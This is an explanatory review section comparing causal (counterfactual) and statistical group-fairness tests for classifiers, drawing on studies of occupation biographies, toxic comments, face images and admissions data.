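If the auditor knows how the data were generated, a statistical test can sometimes replace the causal one. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) identifies which statistical test to use in three common situations. A counterfactually fair predictor can use only the part of the input that the protected attribute does not affect. The relationship between this part and the group in the data determines which statistical gap between groups disappears.

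The first situation is measurement error. Suppose a court wants to predict reoffending, but its data include only crimes that the police reported and prosecuted. Race affects the features and the chance that a crime enters the record, but not the chance of committing one. In a causal graph, arrows run from race to the features and the recorded label, from the features to the true behaviour, and from the true behaviour to the recorded label, but none runs from race to the true behaviour. The part of the input that race does not affect is then independent of race, so counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.

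The second is selection on the label. A hospital's data might include only patients who had laboratory tests, and patients might be more likely to get a test if they have the disease or a higher socioeconomic status. In the causal graph, arrows run from both disease and status to inclusion in the data. Among the included patients, disease and status are associated even if they are unrelated in the population. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to equalized odds, so a fair predictor may give the groups different positive prediction rates, but it treats equally sick patients alike.

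The third is selection on the predictors. A bank has repayment data only for its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and partly because of something connected with their group. Financial features and group therefore both affect who is in the data, and the financial features determine repayment. In this case, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to calibration, which requires that among people who receive the same prediction, the same share in each group truly belong to the class. The nurse classifier in the earlier count table fails this test, because 45 of the 50 women it labelled "nurse" were nurses (90%), compared with 16 of the 20 men (80%).

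Anthis and Veitch checked these results on Adult, a common data set for predicting income. They added an artificial protected attribute, made it affect one of the recorded features, and then created a biased version of the data for each situation. Their counterfactually fair predictor makes two predictions for each person, one as if they belonged to group 0 and one as if they belonged to group 1, and averages them, weighted by the groups' sizes. The table shows this predictor's gaps in percentage points.

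| Source of bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.05 | 9.06 | −81.58 |
| Selection on label | 13.21 | −0.21 | 22.25 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.28 | 7.89 | 0.40 |

In each row, only the gap that should be zero in theory is close to zero. An auditor who used the wrong test would therefore reject a counterfactually fair predictor. Fairness also did not always reduce accuracy. With measurement error, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%).

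These equivalences require that nothing else influences both the protected attribute and the other variables. They also require the link between attribute and label to be "purely spurious", meaning that once we know the group, the unaffected part of the input contains all of the input's information about the label. The simulated data satisfy these assumptions by design, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real data satisfy them.

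### Cancellation on purpose

Anthis and Veitch also assume faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent in the data only if no open causal route or selection effect connects them. This rules out cases where several influences cancel out exactly. Without faithfulness, a counterfactually fair predictor in one of the three situations still passes the matching statistical test, but a predictor that passes may not be counterfactually fair.

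Exact cancellation would usually be a coincidence in nature, but training under a statistical constraint can produce it by design, as the penalty on "she" did when it closed the surgeons' statistical gap. Silva makes the same point about the predictor X − A, in which the direct use of A cancels A's effect through X.

This is a problem for Anthis and Veitch's suggestion that developers could use existing tools for closing statistical gaps to achieve counterfactual fairness. The statistical test is better evidence about a classifier that was not trained to pass it.

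Observed data can still sometimes prove that a direct effect exists. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) develops a test for this in university admissions. The test allows for hidden factors, such as technical skills, that influence both an applicant's choice of department and the decision, but it assumes that these factors are unrelated to sex. If sex has no direct effect on the decision, then an applicant's sex does not change whether a department would admit them. The people it would admit and the people it would reject are separate groups, so their shares cannot add up to more than 100%.

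Suppose, then, that 60% of all male applicants applied to one department and got in, while 50% of all female applicants applied to the same department and did not. At least 60% of people would have to be admissible there and at least 50% inadmissible, which is impossible. Sex must have affected some decisions directly. In general, fairness requires for every department d that

max over s of P(d, admitted | s) + max over s of P(d, rejected | s) ≤ 1

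where s is the applicant's sex. A violation shows unfairness, given the assumptions. But if the data satisfy the inequality, Bhadane and colleagues call the question "undecidable", because both fair and unfair processes could have produced them. This is what they found for the six largest Berkeley departments. They drew a million samples of the admission probabilities that were plausible given the data, and none violated the inequality.

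In one of their examples, a department in effect tosses a fair coin for each applicant, and heads means admission for one sex and rejection for the other. Half of the men and half of the women get in, so the process would pass any test that compares admission rates. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had their sex been different. The signed average causal effect is also zero.

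### Does the text cause the label?

For text classifiers, the choice of statistical test also depends on whether the label or the text comes first. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a classifier counterfactually invariant if its predictions do not change when some attribute Z of a text changes. When Z is a protected attribute, they treat this property as equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

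In one of their examples, a classifier predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. Readers vote after reading the review, so the text causes the label. In another, a classifier predicts how many stars a reviewer gave a film. The reviewer's opinion came first and shaped the review, so the label causes the text. By the same reasoning, the label causes the text in occupation classification, because people's jobs shape their biographies. When people read comments and then label them as toxic or harmless, the text causes the label.

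If the label causes the text, an invariant classifier must satisfy equalized odds. If the text causes the label, the requirement depends on why Z and the label are associated. When the association comes from a common cause, the classifier must satisfy demographic parity. When it comes from how the sample was selected and is purely spurious, the classifier must satisfy equalized odds.

This seems to conflict with the surgeon classifier that ignored pronouns, which had no causal gap but had a true positive gap of 8 points. The two results are compatible because Veitch and colleagues also assume that the part of the text that Z does not affect has no separate association with Z, which they list as the main limitation of their work. If Z is only the wording, mentions of a fellowship break this assumption, because they are more common in women's biographies and do not depend on pronouns. Any difference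 in composition among texts with the same label also breaks it. For an audit by word substitution, the theorem therefore holds only where the two gaps would have agreed anyway.

Veitch and colleagues also tested whether training a classifier to meet the statistical condition makes it respond less to changed words. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with an added penalty for differences between the groups' predictions. One version of the penalty compared the groups overall, as demographic parity does, and another compared them within each true class, as equalized odds does.

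In the first experiment, they added a string of x's to common words such as "the" in randomly chosen reviews, and arranged the data so that the altered words were associated with the review's score. Here the label causes the text, so the matching penalty is the one within classes. With that penalty, changing the words changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews. The best result with the overall penalty was 2.8%, with lower accuracy.

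The second experiment used natural text, with a review's star rating as a stand-in for its sentiment. The classifiers predicted either the review's helpfulness votes or whether the product was tagged "Clothing". To test them, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal direction again made predictions less sensitive to these swaps. The overall penalty enforces demographic parity. In the clothing task, where the label causes the text, it made the classifier more sensitive to words that were not supposed to affect its predictions.

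### Faces with a different sex

Researchers can also compare the two kinds of fairness in image classifiers, because software can now edit a photograph much as an auditor edits a biography. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Five people checked the edits against a list of features such as facial hair and jawline, and the researchers kept 230 images. A second group of five judged that the edit had changed the person's apparent sex in 96.5% of these images. Hair colour and smiling, which were supposed to stay the same, did so in 96.0% of judgements.

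The classifiers predicted whether a person in a photograph had blond hair. Jung and colleagues measured counterfactual disparity, the percentage of predictions that changed when the photograph was edited to change the person's apparent sex, in either direction. They also measured equalized-odds disparity, the largest difference between the sexes in how often people with the same true label received a given prediction. They then trained a classifier with an extra penalty for treating a photograph and its edited copy differently.

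| Training method | Accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Equalized-odds disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 points |
| With the penalty | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 points |

The penalty removed about three quarters of the counterfactual disparity but did not reduce the equalized-odds disparity. That disparity rose by about 4 points, which may be due to chance because the rise is smaller than the standard deviation across the ordinary classifier's four training runs (5.57 points).

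Jung and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a third attribute G, such as hair length, that is correlated with the visible signs of sex but not caused by them. Long hair is more common among women, but giving someone a beard does not shorten their hair. For a counterfactually fair classifier, the theorem states that

|P(Ŷ=y′ | A=0, Y=y) − P(Ŷ=y′ | A=1, Y=y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y=y) · max |P(Ŷ=y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ=y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|

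The left side is the equalized-odds gap. On the right, X_Y is the part of the image that depends on the true label, and X_G and X_G′ are two versions of the part that shows G. The right side is the most that the classifier's answer can change when only G changes, averaged over the rest of the relevant content. For the surgeon classifier that ignores pronouns, the fellowship serves as G. Mentioning it changes recognition by 40 points, so the equalized-odds gap can be at most 40 points, and it was 8.

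To test the explanation, the researchers edited hair length in 160 photographs. This changed 15.27% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.37% of those made by the classifier with the penalty. They suggest that a classifier that can no longer use one easy clue relies more on another. A text classifier that learns to ignore pronouns could likewise rely more on proxy words.

They then trained a third classifier to imitate the ordinary one. Its target for each photograph was the average of the ordinary classifier's outputs for that photograph and its edited copy. This reduced the effect of hair length to 10.85%, the counterfactual disparity to 4.44% and the equalized-odds disparity to 13.23 points, and accuracy was 93.08%. The result supports the theorem because the equalized-odds disparity fell along with the reliance on hair length.

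If faithfulness held, closing the statistical gap in this study should also have closed the causal one. On a second collection of faces, where the task was to detect smiling, one method designed to equalise results across groups cut the equalized-odds disparity from 7.66 to 2.15 points, but the counterfactual disparity fell only from 18.06% to 16.07%. Jung and colleagues conclude that faithfulness probably fails for these images. The evidence from CelebA is less clear, because the same method more than halved both disparities there, the equalized-odds disparity from 47.10 to 19.00 points and the counterfactual disparity from 10.26% to 4.61%.

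## Where do the two gaps disagree in a trained occupation classifier?

The surgeon and nurse tables used invented figures. The main evidence that real text classifiers behave the same way comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained occupation classifiers and tested them for both gaps. They knew of only one earlier study that had tested text classifiers for both, Garg and colleagues' work on toxic comments. Two of the models Chen and colleagues used, BERT and ALBERT, date from 2018 and 2019, so the gap sizes are those of an older generation of classifiers.

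### Nearly 400,000 biographies

The texts come from Bias in Bios, the data set that De-Arteaga and colleagues built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". After keeping the 28 most frequent occupations and removing duplicates, they had 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 words. Chen and colleagues used a copy with about 393,400, because some were no longer available.

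Because gender is taken from pronouns, the data contain only women and men, which De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge leaves some people out. The occupations range in size from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and most are unbalanced by gender. Only 136 of the rappers are women. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) reports 17,236 women and 1,735 men among the nurses, and 1,972 women and 11,301 men among the surgeons.

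Classifiers learn from these imbalances. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a statistical gap (women's rate minus men's) of −16.5 points. Across the 28 occupations, this gap had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of women in the occupation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried an early form of the causal test, in which they deleted first names and swapped the other gender words. This changed the predicted occupation for between 4.6% and 12.2% of the test biographies, depending on the type of classifier. Some changes followed stereotypes. Of the female rappers whom the simplest classifier recognised as rappers only when their biographies used male wording, it labelled 14.7% as models when the wording was female. These percentages are unsigned, unlike Chen and colleagues' causal gap.

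### Measuring both gaps on the same biographies

Chen and colleagues restored the opening sentences that De-Arteaga and colleagues had removed, because even people sometimes struggled to work out the occupation without them. They then replaced the job title with an underscore wherever it appeared, as in "Alice is a _ working at a hospital".

They then trained three kinds of classifier. The first two were BERT and its more compact relative ALBERT, which had already been trained on large amounts of general text and were trained further on the biographies. The third was a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a biography but ignores their order. It has a weight for every combination of word and occupation, adds up the weights of the biography's words for each occupation, and predicts the occupation with the highest total.

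The causal gap is measured with the swap list described earlier, which contains no first names. Any effect a name such as "Nancy" has on the classifier therefore counts towards the composition difference, not the causal gap.

The table gives the overall gaps, in percentage points, for BERT and ALBERT after ordinary training. Each figure is the root mean square over the 28 occupations, averaged over three training runs.

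| | BERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical gap in true positive rates | 7.47 ± 0.90 | 7.85 ± 0.76 |
| Causal gap in true positive rates | 1.46 ± 0.27 | 2.57 ± 0.51 |
| Statistical gap in false positive rates | 0.129 ± 0.004 | 0.127 ± 0.009 |
| Causal gap in false positive rates | 0.033 ± 0.005 | 0.051 ± 0.005 |

BERT's statistical gap in true positive rates is about five times its causal gap, and ALBERT's is about three times. The causal gap is closer to zero for nearly every occupation. The false positive gaps are tiny because most of the roughly 98,000 test biographies fall outside any given occupation, so a few dozen mistakes hardly change the rate.

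A root mean square gives extra weight to large gaps. If 27 occupations had a gap of 2 points and one had a gap of 30, the root mean square would be 6. It also discards the sign of each gap, so subtracting 1.46 from 7.47 does not give BERT's composition difference, which has to be calculated separately for each occupation.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers set up the task. Eshuijs and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT encodings of the Bias in Bios texts without adjusting BERT itself. It was 81.0% accurate, and its overall gap in true positive rates was 16.4 points. Chen and colleagues' BERT classifier was 95.6% accurate, with a gap less than half as large.

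### Architects, pastors and DJs

In the bag-of-words classifier, the two gaps had opposite signs for seven of the 28 occupations. A positive gap favours women, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Occupation | Statistical gap | Causal gap | Statistical minus causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | +0.2 | −3.0 | +3.2 |
| Filmmaker | +0.2 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Pastor | +1.3 | −8.8 | +10.1 |
| Poet | +2.8 | −1.0 | +3.8 |
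| Psychologist | +3.6 | −0.3 | +3.9 |
| Physician | +10.5 | −0.5 | +11.0 |
| DJ | −11.5 | +0.8 | −12.3 |

(For filmmakers, Chen and colleagues print a statistical gap of 2 points. Their own figure for the difference between the two gaps, and the order of the occupations in one of their charts, both imply 0.2.)

The result for architects is very close to that for the invented surgeons, whose statistical gap was exactly zero. The classifier recognised female and male architects at almost the same rate, so comparing true positive rates would have revealed no problem. But changing the same biographies to female wording lowered recognition by 3 points. About three quarters of the architects in the training data are men, and the classifier had learned to treat female words as evidence against the occupation. Other content in the women's biographies offset this effect.

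The wording has a larger effect for pastors. Subtracting the causal gap from the statistical gap leaves a composition difference of 1.3 + 8.8 = 10.1 points, so with the same pronouns, the women's biographies would be about 10 points more likely than the men's to be labeled "pastor".

This estimate is approximate because, as with the 70 nurses, it averages two comparisons, one with every biography in female wording and one with every biography in male wording. About three quarters of the pastors are men, so the comparison in female wording gets about three quarters of the weight. If "she" lowers the chance of a correct prediction more for some kinds of biography than for others, the two comparisons will differ, and the published figures are not enough to separate them. The small number of female pastors also makes the estimate less precise.

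The classifier had large statistical gaps for physicians and DJs, but pronouns caused almost none of either gap. It missed female DJs more often than male DJs, even though female wording such as "she" slightly helped it identify them. Making the classifier ignore pronouns would probably leave most of the gap in place.

The two gaps also had opposite signs for DJs and pastors in ALBERT. The disagreement is therefore less likely to be specific to the bag-of-words method, although both classifiers were tested on the same biographies.

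### Turning the gender words up and down

In a bag-of-words classifier, researchers can change the response to gender words directly. Chen and colleagues multiplied the weights of these words by a number w and left all the other weights alone. Suppose that a biography's other words give it a score of 2.0 for "architect", that "she" has a weight of −0.4 and that "he" has a weight of +0.1. These invented weights produce the following scores:

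| w | Score with "she" | Score with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 (as trained) | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| −1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Raising w widened both gaps, and negative values of w generally reversed their direction. Both tests therefore respond to a bias that the researchers added themselves.

At w = 0, the causal gap was zero for all 28 occupations, as it must be for any classifier that ignores the swapped words. But most of the statistical gaps remained, so the classifier must be responding to proxy words, which are more common in one gender's biographies but are not on the swap list.

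Chen and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained to achieve causal fairness may still be biased towards implicit signs of gender. The experiment supports this but does not show which proxy words are responsible. They could include first names, words such as "husband", or descriptions of the work itself. If female physicians write about treating patients more often than male physicians do, a classifier may recognise them more easily for a reason that has little to do with prejudice.

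De-Arteaga and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the words. They deleted first names, pronouns and titles from the biographies and trained new classifiers on the stripped text. Accuracy stayed about the same and the statistical gaps shrank, but some were still very large. They also trained separate classifiers to guess a person's gender from the stripped biographies. They used equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations, so random guesses would be right half the time and knowing the occupation would not help. The classifiers were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time. The most informative words included "women", "husband" and "mother".

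They also examined how much attention one of the occupation classifiers, a neural network, gave to the word "women". Attention weights are a rough guide to which words influence a prediction. For every occupation, the network gave "women" more attention when it was trained without the gender words. Chen and colleagues' classifier at w = 0 could not adapt in this way because its other weights were learned while the pronouns were still available. A classifier retrained without pronouns might therefore depend more on proxy words than the w = 0 result suggests.

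Chen and colleagues then increased only the weights of the female words, up to five times their original values. For architects, pastors and filmmakers, the statistical gap switched from slightly favouring women to favouring men. The female words already had negative weights for these occupations, but the rest of the women's biographies had offset their effect. Across occupations, the statistical and causal gaps changed in similar ways and differed mainly in their starting values. One would expect this if the composition difference stays roughly constant while the response to "she" grows.

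The classifier's weights alone don't reliably predict the result of the causal test. Female words had a much higher weight than male words for "physician", yet the classifier recognised slightly fewer physicians when the wording was female. This is possibly because it picks the occupation with the highest of 28 scores, and "she" could raise the score for "nurse" more than the score for "physician".

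### How certain are the opposite signs?

Some of the occupations have few people of one gender in the test set, which holds a quarter of the biographies. Eshuijs and colleagues' counts imply about 150 female pastors and 480 male ones. If the classifier recognises a share p of each group, the statistical gap has a 95% margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/number of women + 1/number of men) )

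For pastors, with p = 70%, this is about 8 points. The table applies the same assumed p to four occupations. Its last column is the causal gap times the number of biographies, or the net number of people whose recognition depended on the wording.

| Occupation | Women in test set | Men in test set | Statistical gap | People behind the causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 600 | 1,930 | +0.2 ± 4 | about 75 |
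| Pastor | 150 | 480 | +1.3 ± 8 | about 55 |
| Physician | over 4,000 | over 4,000 | +10.5 ± 2 | about 50 |
| DJ | 53 | 320 | −11.5 ± 13 | about 3 |

The evidence for opposite signs is strongest for physicians, though their causal gap is very small. For architects and pastors, female wording clearly reduced recognition, but the statistical gap could be positive or negative. The DJs' causal gap is based on about three people, and their statistical gap of 11.5 points could also be due to chance. The causal gaps are generally more precise because each biography is compared with its own copy, so differences between people do not add noise.

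The seven occupations were also selected because their two gaps had opposite signs. A gap close to zero can easily change sign in a new sample, so in a new set of biographies some of the seven would probably have gaps with the same sign. The result for architects is better read as a small statistical gap alongside a definite causal one than as proof that the two have opposite signs.

Small groups can also inflate the overall figures. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common summaries of group differences are too high on average, especially when some groups are small. Random errors above and below the true value would cancel in a plain average, but they add up once they are squared or converted to absolute values, so a root mean square is inflated too. If BERT recognised exactly 95% of the women and 95% of the men in every occupation, a test set of this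 size would still produce an overall statistical gap of about 1.8 points. Removing that much noise would reduce the measured 7.47 points only to about 7.2, so small groups explain little of BERT's gap.

Having only three training runs adds more uncertainty. If the ± figures for BERT are standard deviations, the 95% range is about 5.2 to 9.7 points for its average statistical gap and about 0.8 to 2.1 for its causal gap. The ranges are wide but do not overlap. More runs would narrow them but would not make the results for DJs more reliable, because every run uses the same 53 women.

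Gaps calculated from labels can also miss small changes in a classifier's scores. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3, a newer family of language models, sort biographies of professors and nurses from the same data set into those two occupations. Female wording lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. But in the larger model, swapping gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. A shift of 0.5 rarely changed the label because the model's scores were usually far from the dividing line between the two answers.

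## What happens to one gap when training is changed to close the other?

Researchers have tried four changes to training on text classifiers. Rebalancing is meant to close the statistical gap, while counterfactual data augmentation, blindness and counterfactual logit pairing are meant to close the causal gap. Rebalancing shrank both gaps on biographies. On online comments, it brought the gap in positive predictions closer to zero but widened the causal gap.

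### Four ways to change the training

Rebalancing makes group and label unrelated in the training data. By Matton and colleagues' counts, women are 85% of the paralegals but 38% of the attorneys in the Bias in Bios training data. A developer can delete biographies from over-represented combinations of group and label (undersampling), add more to under-represented ones, for example by repeating biographies (oversampling), or keep every biography and change how much each one counts (reweighting). Chen and colleagues tried all three. For reweighting, they used a formula from Kamiran and Calders, which takes the number of examples expected in each combination if group and label were unrelated and divides it by the actual number.

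Women are 40.7% of the 22,315 people in the two occupations, so one would expect 40.7% of the 1,146 paralegals, or 466, to be women. The actual number is 973, so each female paralegal gets a weight of 466/973 = 0.48.

| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female paralegals | 973 | 466 | 0.48 |
| Male paralegals | 173 | 680 | 3.93 |
| Female attorneys | 8,105 | 8,612 | 1.06 |
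| Male attorneys | 13,064 | 12,557 | 0.96 |

With these weights, a mistake on a male paralegal counts about eight times as much in training as the same mistake on a female one. The weights don't change the texts.

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the texts:

1. The developer copies every training text.
2. Software swaps the identity words in the copy, as in the causal test.
3. The copy keeps the original's label, so a nurse's biography with "he" in place of "she" still has the label "nurse".
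4. The classifier trains on the originals and the copies together.

In the enlarged data, "he" and "she" are equally common in every occupation and carry no information about the label. But the copies serve only as additional examples, and training doesn't require the classifier to give both versions the same score.

Blindness guarantees equal scores by replacing every identity word with the same token, IDENTITY, so that the classifier can detect a mention of a group but not which group it is. Garg and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails when a realistic change of group involves other words too, as in "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". De-Arteaga and colleagues tried a similar method, deleting names and pronouns, and compare it to the curtain that orchestras use at auditions. The sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender, so orchestras also roll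 out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off.

Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. A logit is a classifier's score on the log-odds scale, before conversion to a probability. Garg and colleagues' full loss is:

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

Here x is a training text, y is its label, f(x) is the predicted probability and g(x) is the logit. J is the ordinary loss, which is large when the prediction is far from the label. x′ is a counterfactual copy of x, and E averages over the possible copies, though in practice the software picks one at random for each text. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

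The baseline model, for example, gives "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Their logits are +3.89 and −3.89, a difference of 7.78. With λ = 5, the penalty for this pair is 38.9, ten times the ordinary loss of 3.9 for calling the first sentence toxic. If both sentences scored 0.14, the penalty would be zero and the ordinary loss for the first sentence would be 0.15.

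### Repairing the occupation classifier

Chen and colleagues trained BERT on the biographies with augmentation and with each kind of rebalancing. The table gives the overall gaps in true positive rates in percentage points, calculated as before from all 28 occupations and averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 7.47 ± 0.90 | 1.46 ± 0.27 |
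| Augmentation | 95.65% | 6.49 ± 1.16 | 0.14 ± 0.05 |
| Oversampling | 95.69% | 6.16 ± 0.28 | 0.81 ± 0.13 |
| Undersampling | 94.95% | 5.26 ± 0.87 | 0.60 ± 0.08 |
| Reweighting | 95.51% | 4.63 ± 0.29 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |

Augmentation removed about 90% of the causal gap but only 13% of the statistical gap. The statistical gap fell by one point, about as much as it varied from run to run, so the drop may be due to chance. Results were similar for ALBERT, whose causal gap fell from 2.57 to 0.21 points and whose statistical gap fell from 7.85 to 7.27.

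First names probably explain part of this. Both copies of Nancy Lee's biography contain "Nancy" and have the label "nurse", so the classifier can keep associating the name with the occupation. The same applies to every proxy word. Jung and colleagues found much the same with photographs. Adding edited copies to the training set more than halved the counterfactual disparity, to 4.65%, but the equalized-odds disparity fell by only 2.4 points, to 44.71. When augmentation is the only repair, the results for biographies and photographs give little support to the view in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review of the field, that counterfactual augmentation can serve both kinds of fairness at once.

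Reweighting reduced the statistical gap by 38% and the causal gap by 74%, and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. This is probably because it weakens the link between occupation and every sign of gender at once, including pronouns, names and proxy words. A statistical gap of 4.63 points remained. Reweighting only changes how much each biography counts, so it cannot remove differences in what women and men in the same occupation write about.

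The other two forms of rebalancing had less effect on the gaps. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points with undersampling, which discards data. Oversampling had the smallest effect on both gaps, possibly because a classifier trained repeatedly on the same few male paralegals can memorise them.

The timing of augmentation matters too. Chen and colleagues also tested Zari, a version of ALBERT whose developers had used augmentation during its first training on general text. After ordinary training on the biographies, Zari had a causal gap of 2.85 points, no better than ALBERT's 2.57. Augmenting the biographies brought Zari's gap down to 0.22.

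### A perfect classifier with a gap of two points

Chen and colleagues' second task was to detect toxic comments. They started with about 1.8 million labeled comments from Civil Comments, an online discussion platform. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, had released the data. Several annotators judged whether each comment was toxic and, for some comments, which groups it mentioned. Chen and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if more than half of its annotators did. They kept a comment only if the share of annotators who said it mentioned women and the share who said it mentioned men differed by more than 50 percentage points. This left 42,523 comments for training and 5,448 for testing.

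| Training comments | Toxic | Not toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| About women | 2,504 | 22,465 | 10.0% |
| About men | 2,123 | 15,431 | 12.1% |

A classifier that reproduced all these labels would classify 10.0% of the comments about women and 12.1% of those about men as toxic. Its statistical gap in positive predictions would be −2.1 points. Like a perfect classifier in the nurse example, it would satisfy equalized odds but fail demographic parity.

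A classifier would have to make mistakes to satisfy demographic parity. Among 1,000 comments about women and 1,000 about men, it could flag 21 harmless comments about women or let through 21 toxic comments about men. A gap of zero is therefore a poor definition of "fair" for this task if the annotators' labels are right. If the annotators overlooked abuse of women, however, the −2.1-point gap would itself be partly a product of bias.

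### What rebalancing did to the comment classifier

The table gives BERT's signed gaps for the comments in percentage points, averaged over five training runs. A positive gap means BERT labels comments about women, or comments with female wording, "toxic" more often. The last two columns cover only comments that really are toxic.

| Training | Statistical gap, positive predictions | Causal gap, positive predictions | Statistical gap, true positives | Causal gap, true positives |
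|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.79 | +0.89 | −2.77 | +2.33 |
| Augmentation | −3.02 | +0.25 | −2.62 | +0.36 |
| Oversampling | −1.21 | +1.33 | +2.21 | +5.24 |
| Undersampling | −1.54 | +1.67 | +1.61 | +4.56 |
| Reweighting | −1.44 | +1.44 | +2.09 | +4.92 |

Even after ordinary training, the two gaps have opposite signs. The classifier flags comments about men more often, but rewording the same comment to be about a woman makes it slightly more likely to be flagged.

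Oversampling narrowed the statistical gap in positive predictions from −2.79 to −1.21 but widened the causal gap from 0.89 to 1.33. For toxic comments, the causal gap grew from 2.33 to 5.24. Undersampling and reweighting had similar effects. If the ± figures Chen and colleagues report are standard deviations, these increases are too large to be due to chance variation between training runs. All three methods also increased ALBERT's causal gaps, and oversampling raised its gap for toxic comments from 1.90 to 3.99.

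The improvement in the statistical gap is less impressive when compared with a perfect classifier's gap of −2.1 points. The ordinary classifier's gap is 0.7 points below that figure, and the oversampled one's is 0.9 points above it. With roughly 3,200 test comments about women and 2,250 about men, each statistical gap has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so neither classifier is clearly different from a perfect one on this measure. The true positive rates show no clear gain either. The ordinary classifier caught toxic comments about men slightly more often than those about women, and oversampling reversed this difference without much changing its size. The clearest statistical improvement was for harmless comments, which the ordinary classifier recognised 1.28 points more often when they were about women. Oversampling reduced that difference to 0.20 points.

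Augmentation reduced all the causal gaps. The evidence is weak for Chen and colleagues' claim that it also worsened the statistical gaps. The gap in positive predictions changed by 0.23 points, less than the variation between runs, and the gap for toxic comments became slightly smaller.

A developer who monitored only overall performance would have missed all of this. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It was 0.925 after ordinary training and between 0.924 and 0.932 after these repairs.

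Rebalancing can even improve one statistical measure and worsen another. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 160,000 comments from the same platform, giving more weight to rare combinations of group and label. Afterwards, harmless comments that mentioned white people ranked below toxic comments that mentioned no group 88% of the time, up from 78%. But the error rate for comments about Black people, which had been 16.7 points higher than for comments that mentioned no group, was now 22.8 points higher. For comments about gay and lesbian people, the same difference fell from 16.5 to 12.6 points. The groups are small (146 and 129 comments), so these figures are imprecise. More worryingly, the share of harmless comments mentioning white people that received a toxicity score above 0.9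 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. A forum that automatically deleted high-scoring comments would remove them.

### Why the same repair helps one classifier and hurts another

A formula from Matton and colleagues may explain why rebalancing reduced the causal gap for biographies but increased it for comments. This explanation is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which tested it.

Let Y be 1 for texts with a certain label and 0 for the rest, and let s be the gender that the identity words show. Matton and colleagues define

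λ(s) = log [ P(s | Y=1) / P(s | Y=0) ]

which has no connection with the λ in the logit pairing loss. It is positive if s is more common among texts with the label than among the others. They prove that

log-odds of the label for a text with wording s = log-odds based on the rest of the text + λ(s)

The proof uses Bayes' rule. Learning s multiplies the odds of Y=1 by the chance of seeing s in such a text if Y is 1, divided by the chance if Y is 0. The formula assumes that the classifier has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly and that, among texts with the same label, the rest of the content is unrelated to gender.

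Women are 84.9% of paralegals and 38.3% of attorneys, so for the label "paralegal", λ is log(0.849/0.383) = +0.80 with female wording and log(0.151/0.617) = −1.41 with male wording. Changing "he" to "she" therefore adds 2.2 to the log-odds of "paralegal", which multiplies the odds by nine. If the rest of a biography implies a 20% chance that the person is a paralegal, the classifier's predicted probability will be 36% with female wording and 6% with male wording. Reweighting makes women the same share of both occupations, so both values of λ become zero and the predicted probability is 20% with either wording.

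Chen and colleagues found that both gaps tend to favour women in occupations with a higher share of women. So for most occupations, the causal gap, the statistical gap and λ point in the same direction, and removing λ reduces both gaps.

Women are the subject of 54.1% of the toxic comments and 59.3% of the harmless ones, so λ is −0.09 for female wording and +0.12 for male wording. By the formula, changing male words to female ones should lower the log-odds of "toxic" by 0.21, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment it made that label more likely, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Comments about men may contain more of the other words that signal toxicity, in which case female words would signal toxicity only among comments that are otherwise alike. Or BERT may have learned to associate female words with abuse when it was pretrained on general text.

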